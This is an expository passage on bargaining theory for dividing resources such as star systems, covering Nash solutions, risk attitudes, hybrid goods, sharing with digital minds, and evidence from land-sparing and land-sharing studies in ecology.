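With square-root returns, B would have a utility of 71 from an even split but gets only 58. To see why, suppose they start from an even split and each considers demanding one more percentage point, at some risk that the talks collapse. The extra point would raise A's utility by 2 percent but B's by only 1 percent, so A would accept a risk of nearly 2 percent to get it, and B only half that. The product of their gains is largest when one more point would raise both utilities by the same percentage. This happens when A has two thirds and B has one third, where another point would raise each utility by 1.5 percent.

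Economists usually describe this as a disadvantage of risk aversion. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, call it one of the most frequently quoted results in the bargaining literature but find it puzzling. If two risk-averse parties agree on a sure division, the outcome contains no risk, so it is unclear why their attitudes to risk should affect it. The game theorist Alvin Roth answers that the negotiation itself is risky, since neither party knows what the other will do. Volij and Winter object that Nash's model does not include the probabilities of a breakdown.

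They therefore repeat the analysis using economist Menahem Yaari's theory, in which returns to money are always linear and a person's attitude to risk affects only how she weights probabilities. When both parties are risk-averse in this sense, becoming more risk-averse does not change the Nash division. This suggests that B's smaller share in the table comes from its diminishing returns. Expected utility can't separate B's returns from its dislike of risk because it represents both with the same curve.

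Risk aversion can even help a party if the deal is risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave a party worse off than no deal would. A more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept such an agreement. If B already had a few systems and might lose them in a joint expedition, its risk aversion could get it a larger share of whatever the expedition found.

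When the parties bargain can matter even more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that some people might get most of what they want from a few goods with steeply diminishing returns, but have roughly linear preferences over everything else. A small share nearly satisfies them if they bargain while poor, but if they bargain after becoming rich, they compete for the rest like any other party with linear preferences.

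For example, suppose that B's first system is worth 99 to it and the other 99 systems together are worth 1. If both parties start with nothing, the Nash solution gives B one system, for a utility of 99, and A gets the other 99. But suppose B already owns its first system and would keep it if the talks failed. Its utility from any further systems is then linear, so the parties split the remaining 99 equally. B ends up with 50.5 systems and a utility of 99.5, half a point more than in the first case, while A's share falls by half, to 49.5 systems.

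### Galaxies for one side, a small share for the other

Several proposals for how people with ordinary and cosmic ambitions could share the universe rest on the same reasoning. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, most people hold common-sense views, according to which a good society of flourishing humans achieves nearly all possible value. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The first group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, the second settles every other galaxy within reach, and each thinks the result is close to the best possible.

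The first group gives up very little, because more galaxies would hardly improve the future by its own values. The second gives up one galaxy, the Milky Way. By Tomasik's rough figures, the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars, which is 0.05 to 0.2 percent of the about 200 trillion even in the surrounding Virgo Supercluster. Forethought thinks the deal might be possible even if one group were much smaller than the other. Nardo's stratified utopia divides space in a similar way, but its numerical example relied on the parties wanting different places. This deal would work if one side were easily satisfied, and any other galaxy with room for that side's society could replace the Milky Way.

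*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives figures for a similar compromise between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. It compares three policies.

| Policy | Total utilitarian view | Ordinary human view |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Far below the best | Best |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | Best | Potentially disastrous |
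| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps 90% or more as good as the best |

The 99.99 percent figure follows from linear returns, but the 90 percent figure is a judgment about human preferences and depends on how rich the digital minds make everyone. Shulman and Bostrom expect total wealth to grow by many orders of magnitude. If it grew a million times larger, 0.01 percent of it would be a hundred times the world's total wealth today.

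They present the third policy as an attractive compromise, without deriving it from a bargaining solution. A bargain between equally powerful sides would probably give humans more. Suppose a share y satisfies humans to the degree y/(y + k), with k chosen so that 0.01 percent makes them 90 percent satisfied. The Nash solution then gives them about a third of 1 percent, which makes them more than 99 percent satisfied. That is about 33 times their share under the third policy, and it still leaves the total utilitarians with 99.7 percent of everything.

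The digital minds' greater capacity for wellbeing would not give them a larger share in this bargain, because the Nash solution does not depend on the units of utility. Shulman and Bostrom note that weights based on bargaining would keep super-beneficiaries from dominating beyond their bargaining power. But they worry that this approach comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable.

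They think a future in which both sides do well is easier to describe than to maintain. Humans might have to hold on to their small share for a very long time while far more numerous and capable machines held the rest. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds who do well under the arrangement and want to preserve it, including when they design their successors. Enforcing the agreement later may not be morally permissible, however, because a compromise that looks fair in advance might discriminate against digital minds once they exist.

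### Bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers

With more than two parties, most of the resources may go to a tiny minority. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) uses a simple auction to estimate how many people should share power if the future is to go well. It assumes that the correct moral view is linear in resources and divides the powerholders, the people who will shape the future, into three types:

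- Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse societies of flourishing beings, which in the model is the correct goal.
- Rivals also have linear returns, but the same resources can't satisfy both them and the bodhisattvas. They might want to keep space untouched, or to fill it with copies of themselves.
- Easygoers have diminishing returns. They might want a pleasant human society in the Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe.

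Suppose that the resources of space go up for auction after AI has brought about a period of extremely rapid progress. The easygoers bid up prices in the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, but more distant galaxies stay cheap. The bodhisattvas and rivals buy those. If the two types are equally wealthy on average, the fraction of possible value that the future achieves is

B/(R + B)

where B is here the number of bodhisattvas and R is the number of rivals. The formula leaves out the easygoers completely. One bodhisattva and one rival among 10,000 powerholders would end up with about half of the value each, and three bodhisattvas and one rival would leave the bodhisattvas with three quarters.

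The Nash solution has the same pattern. Suppose 98 easygoers each need 0.01 percent of all resources and two linear parties want as much as they can get. If all 100 have equal power, the easygoers together get 0.98 percent and the two linear parties get about 49.5 percent each. If all 100 parties were linear, each would get 1 percent.

In this model, adding powerholders mainly increases the chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva. Let p be the probability that a given powerholder is a bodhisattva and q the probability that she is a rival. With N independently drawn powerholders, the chance of at least one linear party (a bodhisattva or a rival) is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. If there is at least one, the bodhisattvas' expected share of the value is p/(p + q). In Forethought's example, both probabilities are 1 in 10,000.

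| Powerholders | Expected fraction of possible value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

Beyond that point, more powerholders make the result more predictable but don't raise its average.

The 50 percent figure holds only if bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common. Forethought's estimate for bodhisattvas ranges from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. To get it, Forethought multiplies guesses about how many people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, how many of those would reflect in the right way, and how many of those start from the right intuitions. Rivals might be about as common, since they also need unusual ambitions for distant galaxies. But if a tenth of the powerholders were rivals and only 1 in 10,000 were bodhisattvas, the bodhisattvas could expect about 0.1 percent. They gain a lot from the easygoers' indifference but nothing from the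 rivals, because with rivals they still face the linear bargain over one resource.

The model also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Forethought expects them to be much more alike in most cases where power is concentrated, especially if a small group seized it together. A hundred members of such a group might then offer far fewer than a hundred independent chances of including a bodhisattva. The assumption that easygoers are common could also be wrong if growing wealth or reflection makes people's preferences more demanding.

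### Sure shares and gambles

Diminishing returns also give parties a reason to divide a resource rather than gamble for it. A party with square-root returns values a sure half at 0.71, but values a coin toss for everything at only 0.5, the same as a sure quarter. Two such parties could therefore destroy nearly half of the resource and split the rest evenly, and both would still prefer this to tossing a coin for all of it.

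For the same reason, a winner-take-all contest is worse for them than for linear parties. To a party with square-root returns, a 20 percent chance of winning everything is worth 0.2, but a sure fifth is worth 0.45. An opponent with the same returns values its 80 percent chance at 0.8 and a sure four fifths at 0.89. Both gain from dividing the resource in proportion to their chances, even though there is only one kind of resource and neither can do anything for the other's values.

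Increasing returns reverse this. A party whose utility is the square of its share would give up the coin toss only for a sure share of more than about 71 percent, which two parties can't both have. Two agents like Tomasik's, each valuing a different kind of brain by the square of its size, would each get twice as much expected utility from a coin toss as from an even split (0.5 against 0.25).

Whether an agent has increasing returns depends on how far the advantage of size extends. Shulman and Bostrom consider how wellbeing might change with the size of a digital mind. If wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, a fixed amount of resources produces the most wellbeing when it supports vast numbers of tiny minds. If wellbeing grows faster, a few giant minds produce the most. But if there is some best size, even one as big as a planet, a party with enough resources can build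 more minds of that size, and its returns become linear. Tomasik's agent prefers to gamble for the universe because it thinks a larger brain is always a better use of matter.

*Beyond Cake Cutting* (Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2022) studies how to divide resources when the value each party gets can depend in any way on the amount it receives. Energy might be worth nothing to someone beyond what she can use in a day, while shares in a company might become much more valuable once she has more than half. When these values are not linear, lotteries over divisions can give the parties combinations of expected utility that no certain division can.

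On a graph with one party's utility on each axis, the sure divisions between two parties with increasing returns form a curve that bends toward the origin. Lotteries between two outcomes can reach every point on the straight line connecting them, and the line between "A gets everything" and "B gets everything" lies above all the sure divisions in between. For n parties, an efficient combination of expected utilities never requires a lottery over more than n outcomes, so two parties need at most two.

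Volij and Winter note that when both parties are risk-averse, the Nash solution selects a sure division even if lotteries are allowed. When both are risk-loving, it selects a fair coin toss for the whole, even if one loves risk much more than the other. With diminishing returns, by contrast, the more risk-averse party gets a smaller share.

If one party has diminishing returns and the other increasing returns, the best deal may combine a sure share with a gamble. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a simple coin toss for everything can then be worse for both parties than some other lottery. For example, suppose A's utility is the square root of its share and B's is the square of its share. A toss for everything is worth 0.5 to each. The Nash solution gives A everything with probability 1/4, and otherwise gives A one ninth and B eight ninths. This is still worth 0.5 to A but 0.59 to B, so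 slightly raising A's chance of getting everything would leave both strictly better off than under the toss. A always gets something, which matters because its first few systems are worth the most to it, and B has a good chance of the large share it wants.

### Which outcomes stay efficient

Suppose that A's utility depends only on the total amount of bliss and B's only on the total amount of wisdom, and that more is always better for each. Then one sure outcome is better for both parties than another if it contains more bliss and more wisdom. This is true whether or not returns diminish: the hundredth unit of bliss could be worth as much to A as the first, half as much, or ten times as much.

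This follows from a basic point in welfare economics. LibreTexts' *Pareto Optimality* explains that we can stretch or compress a utility scale without changing how it ranks outcomes, and that Pareto's criterion judges allocations without adding up different people's utilities. Stretching the scale does change the attitude to risk that it represents, so the argument applies only when the outcomes being compared are certain.

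It also limits the result about bright and dim systems. Suppose A prefers bright systems only because each produces three times as much bliss as a dim one. However quickly its returns to bliss diminish, A will trade one bright system for more than three dim ones. If B's position is the mirror image, the threshold rule applies again. With three quarters of its preferred kind and one quarter of the other, each party would have only five sixths of the bliss or wisdom it would get from all of its preferred kind and none of the other. The mixed division is efficient only if returns diminish separately for each kind of system, for example because A wants blissful beings to live in both kinds.

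A satiable party is a slight exception, because beyond some point it gains nothing from having more. If B needs only one system, a deal that gives it ten is inefficient. But satiation only removes deals from the efficient set, because any deal that is efficient for a satiable B gives the same utilities as one that would have been efficient if B had always wanted more.

Changing the shape of the returns therefore can't make an inefficient blend efficient. Suppose each system can produce one unit of bliss, one unit of wisdom, or 0.4 units of each. Blending all 100 systems produces 40 units of each, while dividing them equally produces 50 of each. The table shows each party's utility, on a scale where 100 units are worth 1.

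| Returns | Blend with 40 of each | Equal division | Coin toss for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Diminishing (square root) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Increasing (square) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The division beats the blend in every row. If each star system could instead produce 0.6 units of both, the blend would beat the division in every row, with utilities of 0.60, 0.77 and 0.36. The parties with increasing returns would still prefer the coin toss, and would agree to a blend only if it gave each more than 71 units. For the others, the choice between blending and dividing depends on whether a star system can produce 0.4 or 0.6 units of both, not on their returns.

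## When one use of a resource can serve both parties

Suppose two parties are bargaining over 100 star systems. A system used only for one party's values is worth 1 to that party and nothing to the other, while a system used for a hybrid good, such as a society of blissful and wise beings, is worth h to each. Dividing the systems equally gives each party 50, and using them all for the hybrid good gives each party 100h, so the hybrid good is better for both whenever h is more than one half. At h = 0.7, for example, each party gets 70.

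The hybrid may suit one party better than the other. Suppose each hybrid system yields 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. Blending all 100 systems would leave B with 30, less than the 50 it gets from an equal division. But the parties could blend 60 systems and run the other 40 purely for wisdom, which gives A 54 and B 58. Whenever the hybrid's two yields sum to more than 1, some deal gives both parties more than an equal division would. A division can produce any pair of utilities that sums to 100, but no pair with a higher sum. Each hybrid system raises the sum, and the parties can use the remaining systems to compensate the party the hybrid suits less.

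Bargaining power also has less effect when a good hybrid is available. With h = 0.7, blending every system is the Nash solution as long as each party has at least 30 percent of the power. If A has 80 percent, the parties run a third of the systems purely for bliss and blend the rest, so A gets 80 and B gets 47. Dividing the systems would also give A 80, but B would get only 20.

Some hybrids help one party without setting the other back. Tomasik imagines a faction that wants paperclips and has twice as much power as a rival that wants staples, so they would normally divide resources two to one. He then supposes that staples can be designed so that paperclips fit inside them. The staple faction has no reason of its own to add the paperclips, but it can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources. Suppose the staples have room for a fifth as many paperclips as the same resources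 could otherwise make. If the two-to-one split is the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the staple faction 37.5 percent of the resources. The paperclip faction keeps 62.5 percent, but the paperclips inside the staples are worth another 7.5 percent to it, so it gets the equivalent of 70 percent instead of 67.

### The local trade-off curve

A star system usually allows many mixtures of the two pure uses. When all the systems are alike, the best kind of deal depends on the shape of the trade-off curve between those uses within each system.

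If the curve bulges outward, the parties should use the same mixture everywhere. When two systems have different mixtures, their average yield lies on the straight line between two points of the curve, and the curve lies beyond that line. Giving both systems the same intermediate mixture would therefore produce more for A and B alike.

If the curve bends inward, both parties do better by dividing the resources. Every mixture lies inside the straight line between the two pure uses, so the parties could replace any group of blended systems with some devoted only to bliss and others devoted only to wisdom, and both would gain. If the curve is a straight line, blending and dividing produce the same totals, so the parties are indifferent.

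For example, suppose each system has a fixed supply of energy. A fraction x goes to features A wants, and the rest goes to features B wants. Each party's value is its fraction of the energy, raised to a power r. The table shows what each party gets from all 100 systems.

| r | Shape of the curve | Every system blended equally | Systems divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Bulges outward | 71 | 50 |
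| 1 | Straight | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | Bends inward | 25 | 50 |

With r = 0.5, diminishing returns produce a blend because they apply to each system separately. The first bit of energy that A gets in a system adds far more than the last, so A would rather have half the energy in each of 100 systems than all of it in 50. Diminishing returns to the total amount of bliss would not have this effect.

Returns are likely to diminish within a system when a party wants several separate things from every society. Suppose A wants four things equally, and each reduces the wisdom B can get from the same system.

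| What A wants | Value to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| No physical pain | 0.25 | 0 |
| Delight in learning | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Frequent elation | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Elation without interruption | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The parties can start with the items that reduce B's value least. If they include the first three, A gets 0.75 and B keeps 0.75, which is the Nash solution. Adding uninterrupted elation would give A another 0.25 but leave B with nothing. The reasoning is the same as for bright and dim stars, but here the parties apply it to the features of one society, so the result is a blend.

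A curve bends inward when a party wants one exact thing and gets little value from a partial version. If two composers each wanted a hall for their own symphony, they would do better to take turns with the hall than to alternate between the two scores bar by bar, which would please neither.

A single curve can also bulge outward in one place and bend inward in another. The best deal may then combine the two approaches, with the same blend in some systems and a pure use in the others.

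### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik's dispute over wild animals shows how a compromise can draw on several of these effects. In the deal that gives each side a guaranteed 60 instead of an expected 50, the welfarists offer to eliminate 60 percent of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulations of wildlife without the suffering.

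Tomasik also gives an illustrative formula for the whole range of compromises. If the welfarists get w, the ecologists get 100 − w²/100. On this curve, the two sides could get about 62 each. The Nash solution, with a disagreement point of 50 for both, gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

Only the robots and simulations are hybrid goods. Removing insects before large animals helps because the ecologists rank animals differently from the welfarists. Keeping some of every species helps because the ecologists value each additional animal of a species less than the one before.

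How much the robots are worth depends on exactly what each side values. Tomasik expects they would probably still have to suffer somewhat to work properly. He also mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is glad there are predators in his woods even if he never sees them, and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties".

Suppose a hectare of robot wildlife is worth 0.9 to the welfarists. It might be worth 0.6 to an ecologist who mainly enjoys the spectacle. These values sum to 1.5, so the two sides should use robot wildlife. But it might be worth only 0.05 to an ecologist with Dennett's attitude. The sum is then 0.95, and the sides would do better to keep some land as real wilderness and clear the rest of wild animals.

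### Why optimized values are hard to combine

Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. In the star system example, a hybrid use would have a yield close to 1 for each party. Two views can be resource-compatible even if the best use of resources on one view is mostly worthless on the other, and Forethought thinks this is often the case. But it expects such hybrids to be rare between views that are linear in resources and don't discount the future.

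Its argument starts from how people with different values agree today. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences both support better health, because health helps with almost everything. As technology improves, they can aim more directly at what they ultimately value. The life with the most pleasure might then resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. A hybrid therefore works well for these two people only while neither can get much closer to their own ideal.

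Even people who agree on a moral theory may ultimately want different things. Forethought gives the example of two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total wellbeing. They would still have to agree on which brains or other physical structures produce wellbeing most efficiently, and on which experiences are best. The range of possible experiences is enormous. Forethought compares their chance of agreeing, without an objective fact about value to guide them, to that of two people picking the same needle from an astronomical haystack.

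Linear returns make these differences matter more. A party that needs only a little can accept an inefficient design because it has resources to spare, but a party with linear returns loses value on every system that doesn't use the design it considers best. If each party's best design is highly specific, a compromise is unlikely to give either party much more than that party would get from its own share.

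This problem arises even with bliss and wisdom. Suppose that a wise mind needs ten times as much computation as the simplest blissful one and can feel the same amount of bliss. If A wants as much bliss as possible, a system full of wise and blissful minds gives A only a tenth of the bliss the system could produce. If adding bliss doesn't make the minds less wise, the yields are 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so B should make its minds blissful in return for a slightly larger share, like the faction that put paperclips in its staples. But if adding bliss reduces their wisdom by a fifth, the yields are 0.1 and 0.8, and the parties should produce bliss and wisdom separately.

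Forethought's argument relies on value falling steeply as a design moves away from a party's ideal. To see how steeply it has to fall, suppose that all possible designs lie along a line, and that their value to a party follows a bell-shaped curve centered on its ideal. A design one step from the ideal is worth 10 percent less to that party than the ideal itself, a design two steps away is worth 34 percent less, and a design three steps away is worth 61 percent less. The table shows what each party gets, as a percentage of what it would have if it owned every system and built its ideal there.

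| Steps between the two ideals | Each builds its ideal on its half | Each adjusts the design of its half | One halfway design everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 59 | 66 | 66 |
| 5 | 54 | 55 | 52 |
| 6 | 51 | 51 | 39 |

When the ideals are two or four steps apart, the best adjustment is for both parties to move all the way to the halfway design, so they blend everything. At six steps, the halfway design is much worse than dividing the systems, and adjusting the designs gains almost nothing. At five steps, the best deal is to divide the systems, with each party moving its own design a little more than half a step toward the other's ideal. This helps because value falls slowly near the top of a smooth peak, so a party loses very little value when it first moves away from its ideal.

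Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a trade of this kind between two people who each control a galaxy, one who cares about pleasure and one who cares about freedom. The hedonist can make her society freer in ways that reduce pleasure only slightly, and the freedom lover can make his more pleasant in ways that hardly restrict anyone. Each still runs a separate galaxy, so the resources remain divided, but both shares contain some hybrid goods.

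Two ideals can be far apart even if they look alike. Annie and Bob, who worship different gods, agree that no act of worship can serve both gods at once, so for them h is close to zero. Annie and Claudia, the environmentalist, might both accept a small shrine in an untouched forest. The similarity between Annie and Bob makes a hybrid harder to find, because they want incompatible things from the same part of the world.

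Forethought has not measured how steep the peaks would be, and its conclusion is a judgment about what is likely. The argument is most convincing for parties that want as much as possible of one precisely defined thing. A party that wants many different things from each society can offer and ask for more when bargaining, even if it has linear returns to the number of societies.

### How much a blend can gain

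A hybrid can't be worth more to a party than the best use by that party's own values, so h is never above 1. Two equal parties who would otherwise get 50 each can therefore at most double that. Forethought similarly points out that even if the hedonist and the freedom lover each got 99.999 percent of the possible value from both galaxies, each would have only about twice as much as before.

The limit is different when the parties are unequal. A party that would get 10 percent of the resources in a division could do up to ten times as well with a perfect hybrid, while its partner, who would get the other 90 percent, could do only about 11 percent better.

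Blending can gain more when there are more parties. If 100 equal parties divide the resources, each gets 1 percent. A hybrid that was perfect for all of them would give each party 100 times as much value, but it would have to be nearly optimal for 100 different value systems at once. Forethought doesn't expect such a good to exist in most cases. If the values combine well only in pairs, the parties can form 50 pairs, but each party can at most double its value.

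In a large group, however, even a hybrid that falls well short of each party's ideal can be useful. With 100 parties, any use of resources worth more than 1 percent of the ideal to each of them is better than an equal division. A use worth 5 percent to each would give them all five times as much as dividing equally, so goods that everyone values a little can produce much larger gains than hybrids of a few demanding ideals.

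### Measured curves: farming and wildlife

Researchers have measured trade-off curves in a dispute about how to grow food without driving wild species to extinction. These studies concern two aims that one society might have, without any bargaining. They are useful here because whether to combine the aims on the same land or separate them depends on the same kind of curve.

*Farming and the fate of wild nature* (Green, Cornell and colleagues, 2005) compares two approaches to farming. Under wildlife-friendly farming, which later studies call land sharing, farmers accept lower yields so that more wild plants and animals can live on their land. Under land sparing, they farm a smaller area more intensively and leave the rest as natural habitat. Which approach is better for a species depends on how its population density changes as yields rise and on how much food people need.

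Suppose a region has to produce half the food it could if farmers worked all of it at the highest yield, and a certain bird can't live on land farmed that intensively. Land sparing leaves half of the region as forest, so half of the original bird population survives. Under land sharing, farmers work the whole region at half the highest yield. If that reduces the bird's density by 80 percent, a fifth of the population survives, and sparing is better for the bird. If it reduces the density by only 20 percent, four fifths survive, and sharing is better. If density falls in a straight line as yield rises, half survive under either approach.

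Green and colleagues found few data on these curves in 2005, but evidence from several groups of species in developing countries suggested that high-yield farming might allow more species to persist. In 2011, a team led by Ben Phalan published a larger test covering more than 600 species in southwest Ghana and northern India. The team measured crop production and counted birds and trees in forests and on various kinds of farmland. According to the University of Cambridge's *Separating land for nature and land for crops* (2013), most species, both common and rare, would have larger total populations if people farmed as little land and protected as much forest as possible.

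Farmland with some natural vegetation had more species of birds and trees than fields of oil palm, rice or wheat alone. But it produced far less food per hectare, so farmers needed more land for the same harvest, and it was still a poor habitat for most forest species. Comparing one hectare of each kind of farm would therefore have been misleading. The researchers cautioned that sharing might work better in other regions.

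Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss*, combined studies from five continents that used this method to assess 1,766 individual species, including birds, butterflies, beetles, trees and grasses. Most species declined sharply even under low-yield farming, so their curves bent inward and their populations would be largest under land sparing. The advantage of sparing was greater for threatened species and those with small ranges, and it grew with the demand for food.

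Europe was a partial exception. Many wild species there live alongside traditional, low-intensity farming, and keeping some land in that use gave slightly better results. The best plans still combined natural habitat with high yields on most of the farmland. This resembles the mixed deal for star systems, in which the parties devote some systems to a single purpose each and blend purposes in the others. Here the mix arises partly because different species have different curves.

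Other reviews find less support for sparing. Augustiny, Frehner and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical evidence supports neither land sparing nor land sharing*, examined 57 articles and found that only 17 allowed a comparison of the two strategies. In the 27 comparisons these contained, a combination of sharing and sparing did best in 52 percent, sparing in 41 percent and sharing in 7 percent. Many dealt with narrow subjects such as the density of tropical forest birds, and Augustiny and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too sparse to support either strategy in general.

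Part of the disagreement is about which studies to include. Balmford and colleagues require measurements of each species' abundance, data from natural habitats as well as high-yield farms, and yield measurements at every site. They reject the studies with mixed results because each fails at least one of these tests. The yield requirement is hard to dispute, because without it a plan can look good for wildlife just because it produces less food. The reviews also measure different outcomes, and most species can do best under sparing even when the best plan for all species together includes some low-yield farmland.

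Inconsistent definitions add to the confusion. *Biodiversity conservation through land sparing or sharing* (2026), a review of 96 papers, found seven definitions of land sharing and five of land sparing. Studies at a single spatial scale recommended sparing more often, while 67 percent of those at several scales favored a combination of the two. The field's pioneers often reached different conclusions from later researchers. Balmford co-authored the 2005 model, the study in Ghana and India, and the 2025 review, so the findings in favor of sparing are less independent than they appear from the number of species studied.

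*Beyond yields* (Beillouin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a published reply to Balmford and colleagues, disputes that higher yields have to come at the expense of wildlife. It cites evidence that planting trees among crops, or growing cover crops to protect the soil, can both raise productivity and improve the condition of ecosystems. If so, the measured curves describe how people farm now, and much better combinations of yield and wildlife may be possible. This matters even more for star systems, because nobody has built any of the societies that A and B might design.

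They also argue that Balmford and colleagues assume too much about what happens after the land is divided. Loggers or developers may move into the spared habitat if nobody protects it. Higher yields can also lower food prices and increase consumption, so farmers clear more land. Balmford and colleagues agree that this can happen but think it rarely cancels the whole benefit. They report that in Ghana and India sparing would still do better unless such effects eliminated more than about 70 percent of the expected land savings.

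The calculation also assumes that the population of a region is the sum of what lives on each piece of land. Breakthrough Institute's *The important complementary role of working landscapes for protected area effectiveness* objects that studies of density and yield ignore the long-term effects of isolating species. A forest surrounded by intensive farms may gradually lose animals that can't cross them. Adding up separate star systems requires a similar assumption, which could fail if, for example, A's blissful beings needed contact with wise neighbors to stay blissful.

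Meunier (2026), in *Land Sparing and Land Sharing in a Heterogeneous Landscape*, points out that differences in fertility alone are a reason to concentrate farming on the more fertile land. In the model, sparing is the right adjustment when the first increases in intensity do the most damage, but also when the damage curve bends only moderately.

The same is true of A and B when the systems are not all alike. With linear returns, owning all the bright and dim systems would be worth 200 to A and 150 to B. If a hybrid gives each party 60 percent of what it could get from any system, blending everything gives A 120 and B 90. This is better for both than splitting each kind equally, but worse than the 150 and 100 they get when A takes all the bright systems and B all the dim ones. Blending every system would beat that division for both parties only if the hybrid gave each of them more than 75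 percent, not just more than half.

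## Outcomes that cannot be divided and goods that everyone values

Star systems are easy to divide, but some decisions apply to both parties. If A's people and B's people trade with and visit each other, they may need a single legal code. Two religious groups may claim the same hill for a temple. The parties cannot divide such outcomes and each run a share by its own values, so they need another kind of deal.

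### A middle position or a lottery

Suppose the possible legal codes lie on a line from 0 to 1, with A's ideal code at 0 and B's at 1. The parties could adopt a code somewhere in the middle. They could toss a coin to decide whose ideal becomes law, or take turns, with A's code in odd years and B's in even years. One of them could also give way in return for a concession on another issue.

The choice between the middle and the coin toss depends on how each party's loss grows as the code moves away from its ideal. Let a party's utility be 1 − d^k, where d is the distance from its ideal. The coin toss gives each party an expected utility of 0.5 whatever k is, because each gets its ideal half the time and the opposite end the other half.

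| k | How losses grow with distance | Halfway code | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Faster and faster | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Steadily | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Quickly at first, then leveling off | 0.29 | 0.5 |

With k = 2, each party loses only a quarter of what it could lose if the outcome is halfway between what the two want, so both prefer to meet in the middle. With k = 0.5, each loses 71 percent at the halfway point, and both would rather gamble on getting exactly what they want. Claims to a holy site may be like this, since a building that is half one religion's temple and half another's could offend both almost as much as losing the site.

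These are the same shapes as the local trade-off curves for a single star system. The middle position corresponds to a blend. A lottery divides probability between the parties, and taking turns divides time, so both work like a division even though the outcome cannot be divided.

A good middle position protects the weaker party, as a good hybrid does. If A has 80 percent of the bargaining power and k = 2, the Nash solution puts the code at about 0.3, which is worth 0.91 to A and 0.52 to B. If k = 0.5, the solution instead gives A an 80 percent chance of its ideal code and B a 20 percent chance of its own, which is worth 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B.

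If the value of each year adds up, taking equal turns is worth as much as a fair coin toss. A party that values each additional year under its own code less than the last would prefer turns, just as it prefers a sure share of the star systems to a gamble. But turns only work for decisions that people can reverse without much expense or disruption. Laws that change every January would make it too hard to plan a business, and demolishing and rebuilding a temple every year would be impractical.

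A concession on another issue can do better than either. Suppose A would give up 30 star systems to have its own code instead of B's, while B would give up only 10 for the reverse. If they toss a coin for the code and split the 100 systems equally, A can expect the equivalent of 50 + 15 = 65 systems and B 50 + 5 = 55. If A instead gets its code for certain but only 35 systems, A's outcome is still worth 65 systems and B's rises to 65. This is the Nash solution, and it follows the threshold rule, because the code goes to the party that values it more relative to star systems.

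Two sides can't settle a dispute over a site like the Temple Mount by trading if both value it far above anything else they could trade. Their best remaining option may then be a lottery for control of the site or a timetable for sharing it.

### Dividing time or money among shared outcomes

Economists have studied deals of this kind for larger groups. A city may have to divide its budget among a library, a sports center and a concert hall, or a public broadcaster its hours among programs. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) uses one model for dividing time, dividing money and holding lotteries. Each of n people either likes or dislikes each outcome, and her utility is the total share that goes to outcomes she likes. This is an extreme case of losses that level off, since a person loses nothing under an outcome she likes and everything under one she dislikes.

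One minimum standard of fairness for a group of n people is that each person should like the outcome at least 1/n of the time. A stronger standard also protects smaller groups with shared tastes. For example, if 10 percent of a broadcaster's audience have identical tastes, they should like at least 10 percent of what it shows.

Suppose Ann likes films and news, Ben likes only news, and Cara likes only sports. The table shows how four rules would divide the broadcasting time. None of them gives films any time, because everyone who likes films also likes news, and news has more supporters.

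| Rule | News | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: choose what the most people like | 100% | 0% |
| Egalitarian: help the worst-off person as much as possible, then the next | 50% | 50% |
| Conditional utilitarian: each person controls 1/n of the time and gives it to the most popular outcome she likes | 67% | 33% |
| Nash product: maximize the product of everyone's utilities | 67% | 33% |

The utilitarian rule leaves Cara with nothing. The egalitarian rule protects her, but it doesn't account for how many people share a preference. If a thousand more people who liked only news joined, news would still get half of the time.

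The egalitarian rule also rewards lying. Suppose Ann likes both films and news but claims to like only films. The rule then gives a third of the time to each kind of program, so she likes two thirds of the broadcasts instead of the half she would get by telling the truth. A cable company could prevent this by blocking the news channel for anyone who claimed to dislike it, and Aziz and colleagues prove that with such exclusion nobody gains from lying under this rule. A legal code can't exclude people in this way, because everyone has to live under it.

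In *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (2003, final version 2005), Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong found that no rule can at once be efficient, make honesty the best policy and guarantee each of n people a share of 1/n. They conjectured that no efficient rule that makes honesty the best policy can guarantee everyone any share above zero, and they proved a weaker version of this.

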